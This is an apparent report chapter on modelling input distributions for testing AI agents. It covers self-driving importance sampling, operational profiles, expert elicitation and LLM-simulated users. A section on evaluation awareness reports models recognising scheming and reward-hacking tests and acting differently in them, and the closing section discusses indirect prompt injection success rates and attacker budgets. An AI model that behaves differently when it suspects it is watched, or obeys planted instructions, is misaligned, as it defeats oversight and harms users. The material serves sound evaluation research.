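Engineers have developed importance weighting furthest for self-driving cars, where crashes are rare and other drivers' behaviour can be measured. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) takes its driving distribution from two University of Michigan projects that recorded ordinary drivers. It uses only highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, on dry roads in daylight, which left about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes.

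They sorted the data into six situations, such as following another car or changing lanes beside one. In each situation a driver has 33 options: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of acceleration. They used how often drivers chose each option, given the cars' speeds and distances, as its probability in the simulator. Every second, each simulated driver picks an option at random with these probabilities. The resulting speeds and gaps between cars closely matched the recorded ones.

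For accelerated testing, the simulator calculates how likely each nearby driver is to make a given move and how likely that move is to cause a crash. It multiplies the two and makes the most dangerous driver's risky moves more probable, without changing how the other drivers behave. This changed fewer than 2% of the moves near the test car. Each crash gets a weight equal to the natural probability of the altered moves divided by their probability in the test. To reach the same precision as testing in natural traffic, one simulated car needed about 1/500 as many tests and another about 1/6,000 as many.

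In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when to make these changes. The simulated car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 accelerated tests, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million natural ones. After weighting, the crash rate from the accelerated tests matched the natural rate within the margin of error. They also drove a real car on a test track among simulated vehicles and estimated its crash rate from 156 tests, where natural traffic would have required about 25 million.

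The agreement shows that the weights recover the crash rate in the simulated natural traffic, but neither it nor more accelerated tests can show whether that traffic matches real roads. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the recorded ones, the estimated rate of crashes caused by a single cut-in would be half the true rate. A move that no recorded driver made has zero probability in both versions of the simulator, so the crashes it would cause never appear. The 2021 data also exclude rain and night driving, and the later study leaves weather for future work. A poor guess about how the test car will react is less harmful, because the weights correct for it and it mainly reduces the speed-up.

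An agent's users have far more than 33 options, and there is no comparable record of how often they choose each one in each situation. Even if such a record existed, the frequencies could change once the new system was in use. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), which describes a more realistic traffic simulator, warns that people may drive differently around a self-driving car than around one another.

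## Distributions elicited from experts and intended users

The driving simulators were based on recordings of real traffic, but a company launching a new kind of agent has no usage logs. Even when logs exist, they may contain no examples of a new capability or a rare kind of misuse. In either case, the assessor has to ask experts and intended users how often they expect each kind of demand to occur.

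### Musa's five steps

Few people could say offhand what share of an agent's work will be, for example, bulk deletions. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) divides the question into five steps, each subdividing the shares from the step before. Suppose a developer plans to sell an agent that maintains companies' sales records.

1. The customer profile divides the expected use among groups of buyers. The developer expects small firms to account for 60% of demands and large firms for 40%.
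2. The user profile divides each group's use among kinds of user. Administrators make 10% of the demands at small firms and 20% at large ones, or 14% overall. Sales staff make the other 86%.
3. The system-mode profile covers the different ways of running the product. Sales staff always watch the agent work, but administrators leave half their tasks to run overnight. These overnight tasks are 7% of all demands.
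4. The functional profile lists what users want done in each mode. Sales staff ask the agent to look up a record 70% of the time and to update one 30% of the time. Administrators' daytime requests are all updates. Overnight, 80% of their tasks import records and 20% delete duplicates.
5. The operational profile lists what the software does to carry out each function. In 90% of the deletion tasks, the agent removes duplicates one at a time. In the other 10%, it runs a script that removes thousands at once.

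| Operation | Calculation | Share of demands |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | 86% × 70% | 60.2% |
| Update a record | 86% × 30% + 7% | 32.8% |
| Import records overnight | 7% × 80% | 5.6% |
| Delete duplicates one at a time | 7% × 20% × 90% | 1.26% |
| Delete duplicates with a bulk script | 7% × 20% × 10% | 0.14% |

The bulk script could do the most damage, and its estimated share of 0.14% is also the least certain because it is the product of four guesses (14% × 50% × 20% × 10%). If each guess is too low by a factor of two, the true share is 2.24%, or 16 times the estimate. The estimated share of look-ups can be too low by a factor of 1.7 at most, since the true share can't exceed 100%. Extra tests of the bulk script, like the padding described earlier, would protect the developer against much of this error.

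Real profiles can be even more uneven. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives a profile for a call-forwarding service, adapted from an AT&T project, in which shares range from 18% for the most common type of call to 0.0001% for recovering from a hardware failure. A test of 500 cases in those proportions would almost certainly include no recoveries. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) therefore advises running every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and non-critical.

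They also treat guessing as a last resort, and advise developers to look first for records from an earlier release or a similar product, then for business data, such as the forecasts that justified building the product. They estimate that the procedure takes about half an hour of staff time per operation, for a list of 20 to several hundred operations. Their version starts by listing everything that can start an operation, including other systems and the product itself. This suits agents, which may start work on a schedule or after a message from another agent.

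An estimated operational profile can be wrong. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) compared the reliability that engineers at Bell Labs expected from testing with the reliability they measured in a beta test, and attributed the gap to differences in the operational profile.

### Asking experts and scoring their answers

Structured methods ask experts for quantiles, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, because a single best guess doesn't show how uncertain the expert is. An assessor might ask how many of the next 100,000 tasks will use the bulk script. An expert who answers 20, 140 and 1,500 is 90% sure that the number lies between 20 and 1,500, and thinks it equally likely to be above or below 140.

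Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, tests whether such ranges are reliable. Experts also answer "seed" questions, for which the assessor knows the answers or soon will. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the median, nine between the median and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An expert whose counts are 4, 5, 5 and 6 scores about 0.0001, because half the true values fall outside the 90% ranges.

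Experts could score well on calibration by always giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones:

weight = calibration score × information score, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff

Calibration scores vary much more between experts than information scores do, so one or two experts often get most of the weight. Someone assessing an agent could take seed questions from published usage data. For example, experts who haven't read Liu and colleagues' paper could estimate the share of Copilot turns with a tool failure, which the paper reports as 9%.

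Consensus methods rely on discussion instead. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and then revise their answers. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a live discussion but doesn't require agreement, and the assessor averages the final answers. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this format to reduce overconfidence.

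### How accurate the answers are

The best evidence on performance weights comes from using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the studies when calibration was multiplied by information. But the gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration alone was somewhat worse than with equal weights. This is only a modest argument for using performance weights to estimate rare misuse, where a range that misses the true value can be worse than one that is too wide.

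Weighting experts by performance may also make little difference. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, re-examined a 2019 study in which 22 specialists used Cooke's protocol to estimate how far melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equally weighted one, at about 120 millimetres.

Experts' forecasts were far too high in a rare direct test on AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the result of a randomized trial. The trial gave novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. With help from mid-2025 language models, 5.2% succeeded, but the median forecast was 27%. The median virologist said 40%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate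 forecasts) said 16%. Only about four people with language model help succeeded, so the underlying rate could be from about 1% to 13%, but all three medians are above that range. The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that superforecasters do better than specialists.

The same people also estimated the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial result and one another's forecasts, but nobody knows yet whether the later forecasts are more accurate. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a related survey of 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language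 models gained certain abilities.

None of these studies asked how often users would make each kind of request. Intended users may know their own routines better than virologists know what novices can do, but they have no experience with an agent that doesn't exist yet.

### Elicited models of AI misuse

Several recent studies use elicitation to estimate how much AI will help attackers. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. They told the experts that the chance was 25% without a model, then showed them five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty from the Cybench benchmark. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the chance if that puzzle was the hardest the model could solve.

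The study invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, and the study excluded two of them for misunderstanding it. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Discussion corrected some apparent mistakes. For example, one expert lowered an answer for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%. Discussion also widened the gap between the two groups. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group settled on 55–60%, and the two in the other said 33%. The first group thought that solving such puzzles would greatly help unskilled criminals, while the second thought real malware work was too messy for the puzzles to show much. This disagreement about the benchmark was the main source of uncertainty in the result.

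Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of attack for SaferAI, a research organization. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each quantity had to be estimated at five levels of AI capability, so the model of ransomware attacks on small firms alone required 50 estimates per expert in each round. Human experts therefore estimated the effect of AI only for that model, and language models estimated it for the other eight.

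The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a count has no upper limit. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average didn't reliably give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

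Across the nine models, no single factor consistently drove the increase in harm, although attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. All four contributed about equally to the uncertainty. In two of the models, current AI appeared to reduce the expected harm, and Murray and colleagues trace this partly to the shape of the ranges. For quantities, they calculate the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

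Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 300, which gives a mean of 65. If an estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely value by 10%, to 22, but gives a range of only 15 to 40, the calculated mean falls by more than 60%, to about 24.

Estimates of the number of attackers and their attempts could help estimate the share of hostile demands in an input distribution. Suppose experts expect between 200 and 2,000 people to misuse an agent, each making between 50 and 500 attempts a year. Together they would make between 10,000 and 1 million hostile demands a year. If the agent receives a billion demands a year, the hostile share is between 0.001% and 0.1%, a 100-fold range. Doubling or halving the agent's failure probability on hostile demands would change its estimated failure rate much less than moving from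 one end of that range to the other.

Anyone using the SaferAI numbers this way would first have to convert them, because an "attempt" in these models is an attack on a victim, which might involve hundreds of requests to an agent or none. SaferAI also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, so the models leave out how often its safeguards work. That rate would change as attackers looked for the weakest point.

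### Language models as stand-ins for experts

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas with different security backgrounds. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Given the trial of laboratory skills, the humans may have been the ones who were wrong.

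Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. The panels received various AI agents' success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks, then estimated the success rate of an agent left out of the data. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for using the average of the other results. Their stated ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

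The panels' accuracy came mostly from knowing which agents were involved. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. An assessor estimating how people will use a new product may have no comparable results to reason from. If usage data from similar products exist, the assessor's task is more like the one the panels did well.

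Asking one model the same question under different personas adds little independent evidence. On the ransomware questions, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 points after. Answers from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 points after. An assessor would learn more about the uncertainty by using several models and recording their answers before discussion.

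Simulated panels can still help find badly worded questions. One briefing listed a 30% chance that a ransomware victim pays and a payment of $550,000 when one does. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five personas in each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000. Stating explicitly that the figure assumed a victim who pays brought GPT-5.1's estimate within 6% of the human median. The same confusion could distort an expert's estimate of a usage share. In the sales-records example, the bulk script accounts for 10% of deletion tasks but 0.14% of all tasks, so an expert who gave one share when asked for the other would be off by a factor of about 70.

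### Occupational task lists

Surveys of workers offer a ready-made list of tasks. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database describes hundreds of occupations and includes workers' ratings of each task's importance from 1 to 5. These ratings don't measure how often a task occurs, which limits their use as weights.

Suppose an office administrator rates the importance of restoring a database from backup as 5 and of answering a routine email as 3, but restores a database twice a year and answers 10,000 emails. Weighting by importance would make restorations 62.5% of the input distribution, when they are 0.02% of the tasks performed. If an agent fails on 10% of restorations and 0.1% of emails, the importance-weighted failure rate is 6.3%, while the rate per task is about 0.10%. Importance is more useful as a measure of how serious a failure would be, which the assessor can report separately.

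O*NET also collects ratings of how often workers do each task, on a seven-point scale from once a year or less to hourly or more. These ratings are closer to what an assessor needs, but the top category doesn't distinguish a task done ten times a day from one done a hundred times. They also don't measure which tasks people would give to an agent. Anthropic's first Economic Index report, from February 2025, found that computer and mathematical tasks made up about 37% of conversations with Claude, although those occupations employed about 3.4% of US workers. Tasks written by professionals have the same limitation. Each task can be realistic, but a collection with equal numbers from each profession is a test profile and doesn't forecast how people will use an agent.

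### The objection of false precision

A figure such as 0.14% looks like a measurement even when it comes from four guesses. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) already listed confidence in the operational profile among the practical limitations of testing software on realistic inputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, still describes getting well-calibrated numbers from specialists as a challenge. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their nine models.

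But a tester who doesn't estimate the shares still has to choose a mix of tests, and that mix becomes the assumed distribution. Testing the five sales-record operations equally and averaging the results would treat the bulk script as 20% of use, about 140 times the elicited share. The four guesses would have to be very wrong to be less accurate than that. Musa similarly argued in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* that having a profile is far better than not having one, even if the rates contain errors. The article gives no measurements of how large those errors can be.

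This reply justifies writing the shares down, but not reporting the result to two decimal places. If the experts' range for the bulk script is 0.02% to 1.5%, the assessor should calculate the failure rate at both ends. Murray and colleagues also argue that publishing specific numbers lets other experts see exactly where they disagree. A reader who thinks administrators will run most of their tasks overnight can change the 50% and recalculate.

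Developers can also test elicited shares once the product is in use. Musa and Williams recommend building software to record which operations it runs. A developer who keeps the original estimates can compare them with that record and use the results as seed questions to decide whose forecasts to trust for the next release.

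## Simulated users and written scenarios

After estimating how often each kind of demand will occur, an assessor still needs someone to make those demands and answer the agent's questions. Hiring people for every test is slow and expensive, so developers usually have a language model play the user. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of running an agent once through 279 customer-service tasks at about $40.

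### How a language model plays the user

Most later work builds on the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents that handle customer service for an online shop and an airline. The agent can look up and change records in a database and must follow a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is also sad, in debt and "very brief". The model writes her messages until it produces a stop marker. A program then compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent told her everything she needed to know.

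Each part of this setup fixes a different part of the input distribution.

| Choice | Example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Sad, in debt, very brief | Wording, tone and patience |
| Goal | Return one item, exchange two others | The class of demand |
| Hidden information | Preferences that the agent has to ask about | How much the agent must find out, and when |
| Stopping rule | The simulated user writes a stop marker | Session length, and how often users give up |

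Each kind of task's weight in the overall result depends on how many tasks of that kind there are and how the assessor averages them. GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues weighted the two domains equally and reported an average of 48.2%. Weighting each of the 165 tasks equally would give 53.3%, and a company with nine shop requests for every airline request would see 58.6%.

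Yao and colleagues also rewrote each customer's instruction until it allowed only one correct outcome, running every shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. This makes automatic scoring possible, but it leaves out customers who haven't decided what they want.

τ²-bench adds a telecom company whose simulated customers have a mock phone and can, for example, turn off airplane mode when the agent asks. Barres and colleagues combined simple faults into 2,285 possible tasks and selected 114, balanced by type and number of faults. They then randomly gave each task an "Easy" customer who knows the subject, a "Hard" one with little technical knowledge, or no persona. These shares are a test profile and don't estimate how common such customers are. Agents tended to do better with Easy customers than with Hard ones. With no persona, they did about as badly as with Hard customers or worse,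 so leaving the persona blank is not a neutral choice.

Simulated users also make mistakes. Annotators who read a sample of conversations found errors by the simulated user in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Most were harmless, but in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively, the error made the task impossible. Even a perfect agent would therefore appear to fail about 13% of the airline tasks. A failure rate as low as customer A's 0.31% can't be measured this way unless someone first removes the conversations where the simulated user made the task impossible.

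The stopping rule can also remove failures in which the customer gives up, as real customers sometimes do. *InfoPO* (2026) includes a tuned version of the telecom guidelines that tells the simulated user to be cooperative and to stop only when the goal is complete. For example, a simulated customer who wants an "excellent" connection is not allowed to settle for a "good" one.

### The same agents with real users

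Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited nine groups from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Eight groups had about 40 people each, and one had 22. Each participant tried four of 18 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from zero to five successes in five simulated runs. This selection set the average success rate with simulated users at 50%. With US participants, it was 45.2%.

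The averages are close, but the results differ at individual levels of simulated success. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. Chance could explain part of the first gap, because an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the second gap, although each level had only three tasks.

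The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34. The last column is the average difference between simulated and human success rates across the six levels, ignoring its direction.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Difference from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
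| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |

Simulated users were the worst substitutes for Indian participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers, a statistically significant difference. Differences between countries were not significant. Among people over 55, the gap between the two dialects was almost 19 points, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. An assessor who uses one generic simulated user can't detect this gap.

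The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people role-play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent, and each of 31 language models also served as a simulated user. The agent failed in 36.4% of conversations with people. With most of the general-purpose models as users, it failed less often, in as few as 22.2% of conversations.

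Zhou and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode". People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, and GPT-4o in 1.0%. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns, and people in 15.3%. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas a real customer might start with a first name and a vague request. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with 1,000 real dialogues from 16 domains and found a similar lack of friction.

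Some simulators came much closer to human users than others. When Zhou and colleagues compared success rates by task difficulty, the rates with GPT-4o as the user differed from those with people by 9.6 percentage points on average. The rates for separate groups of human participants differed from one another by 8.1 points.

An agent's measured failure rate can depend heavily on which model simulates the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept the same agent and changed the simulated user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, which lowered the failure rate from 33.0% to 24.1%. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference. On the same written shop tasks, GPT-4.1 failed 22.8% of the time when GPT-5 played the customer and 49.1% when GPT-5-mini did.

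Results with paid participants are also an imperfect standard. Seshadri and colleagues sampled 45 failures with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some of the human mistakes may come from misreading the script, which real customers don't have. Automatic scoring adds errors too, and a more realistic simulated user wouldn't fix them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful. Of the conversations that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

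### Fitting simulated users to real conversations

The simplest fix is to tell the model simulating the user to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on their own findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the average difference in success rates grew from 18 points to 29. Seshadri and colleagues had better results from limiting the simulated user's politeness, which reduced the error for some of the worst-represented groups.

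Zhu and colleagues instead took habits from real conversations in the WildChat collection. For each of 7,275 user profiles, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 commands, such as to repeat words for emphasis, and included examples from that user's messages. With these commands, the simulated users matched the real ones in 45.3% of a judge's comparisons, up from 24.2%. Averaged over six simulating models, the agent's success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points on the airline tasks and 3.5 on the shop tasks, but it rose in three of the 12 combinations of model and domain.

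Removing τ-bench's own hand-written moods and habits had a larger effect on the shop tasks, raising the average success rate from 61.4% to 68.4%. The increase was almost 17 points with GPT-4o as the customer and less than two with GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues say this is because models exaggerate such directions, each to a different degree.

Other researchers train a model specifically to imitate users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b on what real users had written to assistants. Assistants did worse with UserLM-8b than with ordinary models playing the user, and the researchers attributed this to its greater realism. But an assistant can also do worse because the simulated user is confused. Zhou and colleagues found that UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It scored 62.0 out of 100 on their index of similarity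 to people, while the best ordinary model scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, mainly tested how closely outcomes with simulated users matched those with human users. Their system, CUE, learned from about 170,000 conversations to convert a recorded session into a set of numbers, and then into written instructions for a simulated user. They tried to reproduce 483 of the human conversations on τ-bench tasks, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each simulated success rate and the human rate.

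| Simulated user | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT 5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| WildChat profiles from Zhu and colleagues | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

CUE helped with Gemini, made no difference with GPT and made results worse with Llama. The WildChat profiles came from real people but increased the error with all three models. Kantharuban and Mueller conclude that a simulated user that sounds human won't necessarily produce human-like outcomes, and that developers should check outcomes directly.

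A simulated user also has to react sensibly to an agent unlike those in its training data, since the purpose is usually to test a new agent. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a test of this at Google. Shoppers held more than 4,000 conversations with either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one. A simulator given only written directions stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. Two others, one given examples from real conversations and one trained on them, became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, even though they had learned only from conversations with the helpful assistant. This is the best evidence here for fitting simulators to logs. However, an automatic detector recognized nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial.

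Progress is hard to judge because the measures of realism are unreliable. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a small trained simulator that scores 65.7 on an index of simulation ability, slightly above Claude Opus 5 at 64.9, but the index covers skills such as role play rather than agreement with human success rates. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Sets of measures from three earlier studies detected only five or six of the ten, and their combined scores were higher for the users that approved broken work. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults. Making simulated users stop too early raised some realism scores, because the normal simulated users sent more messages than real people do.

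### Evaluation awareness

Many safety tests use written scenarios, in which the tester invents the whole situation, including the files, emails and events the agent encounters. A model may recognize such a situation as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The input distribution is then unrepresentative, because demands that look like tests are much more common in testing than in use. Suppose an agent misbehaves on 2% of demands that look ordinary and 0.2% of those it takes for tests. If it recognizes 99% of the test demands, the measured rate is about 0.22%. If it takes 5% of real demands for tests, the rate in use is about 1.9%, nearly nine times as high.

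Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 recognizes tests. The model produced the conversations, and separate copies of it labelled each one as a test or real use. A separate monitor looked for reasoning about oversight, such as how someone would score the answer.

| Source of the conversations | Labelled as tests | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
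| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.12% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Across the traditional tests, the detector labelled 98.9–100% of conversations as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real traffic largely involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

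Reweighting can't correct for a difference this large. Only about one in 10,000 scheming-test conversations passed as real use, compared with 94.6% of real conversations, so conversations that pass are over 9,000 times as common in real use as in the test. None of the SWE-Bench or reward-hacking conversations passed, so there are none to reweight.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working, and the AIME results show that this gap can be large. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore measures prompted and unprompted awareness separately. The wording of the question also matters. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated some transcripts above 0.89 for being a test when asked about their origin, but at most 0.05 when asked about their motivation. The alignment tests are more worrying than AIME because,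 according to Williams and colleagues' monitors, awareness affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replays.

The UK institute also distinguishes between signs of a test in the environment and signs in the task. More realistic files and users can remove the signs in the environment. Those in the task may be unavoidable, because a model that has never controlled anything dangerous has good reason to suspect a test when it seems to be given such control. Replays start from real conversations, so they mostly avoid both kinds of sign, but few of them give the model control of anything dangerous. Replays may also become easier to recognize, as GPT-6 Astra's frequent mentions of testing in replayed coding tasks suggest.

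### What simulated inputs are good for

Simulated users are most useful for situations that no log contains. A developer can have a simulated user ask the sales-records agent to run its bulk deletion script in hundreds of different circumstances and estimate how often the agent fails. The script's share of real use then has to come from another source. For products with little interaction data, *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, by Zhang, Ling and colleagues, bases the simulated personalities on a company's operational figures. If the agent deletes the wrong records in a plausible scenario, the developer has found a real fault, however unlikely the scenario is. A run without failures is weaker evidence that the agent is reliable, because the simulated users may be too easy to serve.

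Simulated users can also help compare agents when the simulation's bias affects all of them equally. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), the pattern of results across several models stayed largely the same when DeepSeek-Chat replaced GPT-4o as the simulated patient. This is encouraging, but both simulated patients could be too cooperative in the same way.

Testing two agents with the same simulator can bias their estimated failure rates by different amounts. Suppose agent X fails on 10% of clear requests and 50% of vague ones, while agent Y fails on 15% and 30%. If simulated users are vague 5% of the time, X looks better, failing 12% of the time against about 16% for Y. If real users are vague 40% of the time, Y is better, at 21% against 26%. A simulator may also rate one agent more leniently than another, and none of the three earlier sets of measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues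 tested detected that fault.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. With 200 independent human conversations and a success rate near 64%, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. That many conversations would be enough to reveal an error as large as the 14-point one they found, but far too few to check the rate of a rare failure.

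## Adversary models and repeated attacks

Unlike a customer asking for a refund, an attacker searches for the request that the agent is most likely to get wrong and keeps trying variations until one works. The attacker's input distribution therefore depends on the agent's weaknesses, so testers need an adversary model instead of recorded request frequencies.

### From an average to a maximum

The failure-rate formula averages over classes of demand, but an attacker who knows which class the agent handles worst makes every attempt in that class. The average over the hostile classes then equals the highest failure probability among them.

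An attacker who can choose the setting could have a much higher success rate than the average across all attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a public competition in indirect prompt injection, in which participants planted instructions in the emails, files and web pages that agents read. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of all attempts succeeded, but the rate was nearly twice as high, at 16.2%, in scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen.

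An attacker who doesn't know which class is weakest can search for it. Suppose an agent faces ten classes of hostile input and fails on 20% of attempts in one class and never in the others, so its average failure rate across the classes is 2%. An attacker who knows the weak class has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. An attacker who doesn't know it can reach the same 89% with ten times as many attempts, by making ten in each class for a total of 100.

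### Hostile share, attempt budget and success per attempt

The hostile share is the fraction of demands that come from attackers. As with any other class, the contribution of these demands to the failure rate is their share multiplied by their failure probability, which here is the attacker's probability of success per attempt.

Suppose an agent receives a billion demands a year, 0.01% of them are hostile, and 1% of hostile attempts succeed. That makes 100,000 attempts and about 1,000 successes, or one per million demands. This rate doesn't show how many attackers succeed at least once, which depends partly on how many attempts each one makes. If each attacker makes 100 attempts at one target, there are 1,000 attackers. About 634 of them would succeed at least once if every attempt had an independent 1% chance, but only ten would if every attempt succeeded against ten attackers' targets and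 none succeeded against the rest.

The hostile share has the weakest evidence of the three quantities. Competitions can't measure it because every participant is an attacker. A company's logs include only the attacks that someone recognized, and the elicited misuse figures described earlier left a 100-fold range. Anthropic points out in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. The number of hostile demands therefore depends on how many agents visit the page as well as on how many attackers there are.

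Testers usually choose the attempt budget, and published figures use anything from one attempt to 1,000. Participants in the 2026 competition made about 585 attempts each on average, but they had prizes to win and no risk of arrest. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker blocked for good, the attacker's overall chance of success is at most about 17%, however many attempts they plan. Blocking gives little protection if the attacker can open another account.

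Success per attempt has by far the most evidence, though every figure depends on the attackers and scenarios in the test.

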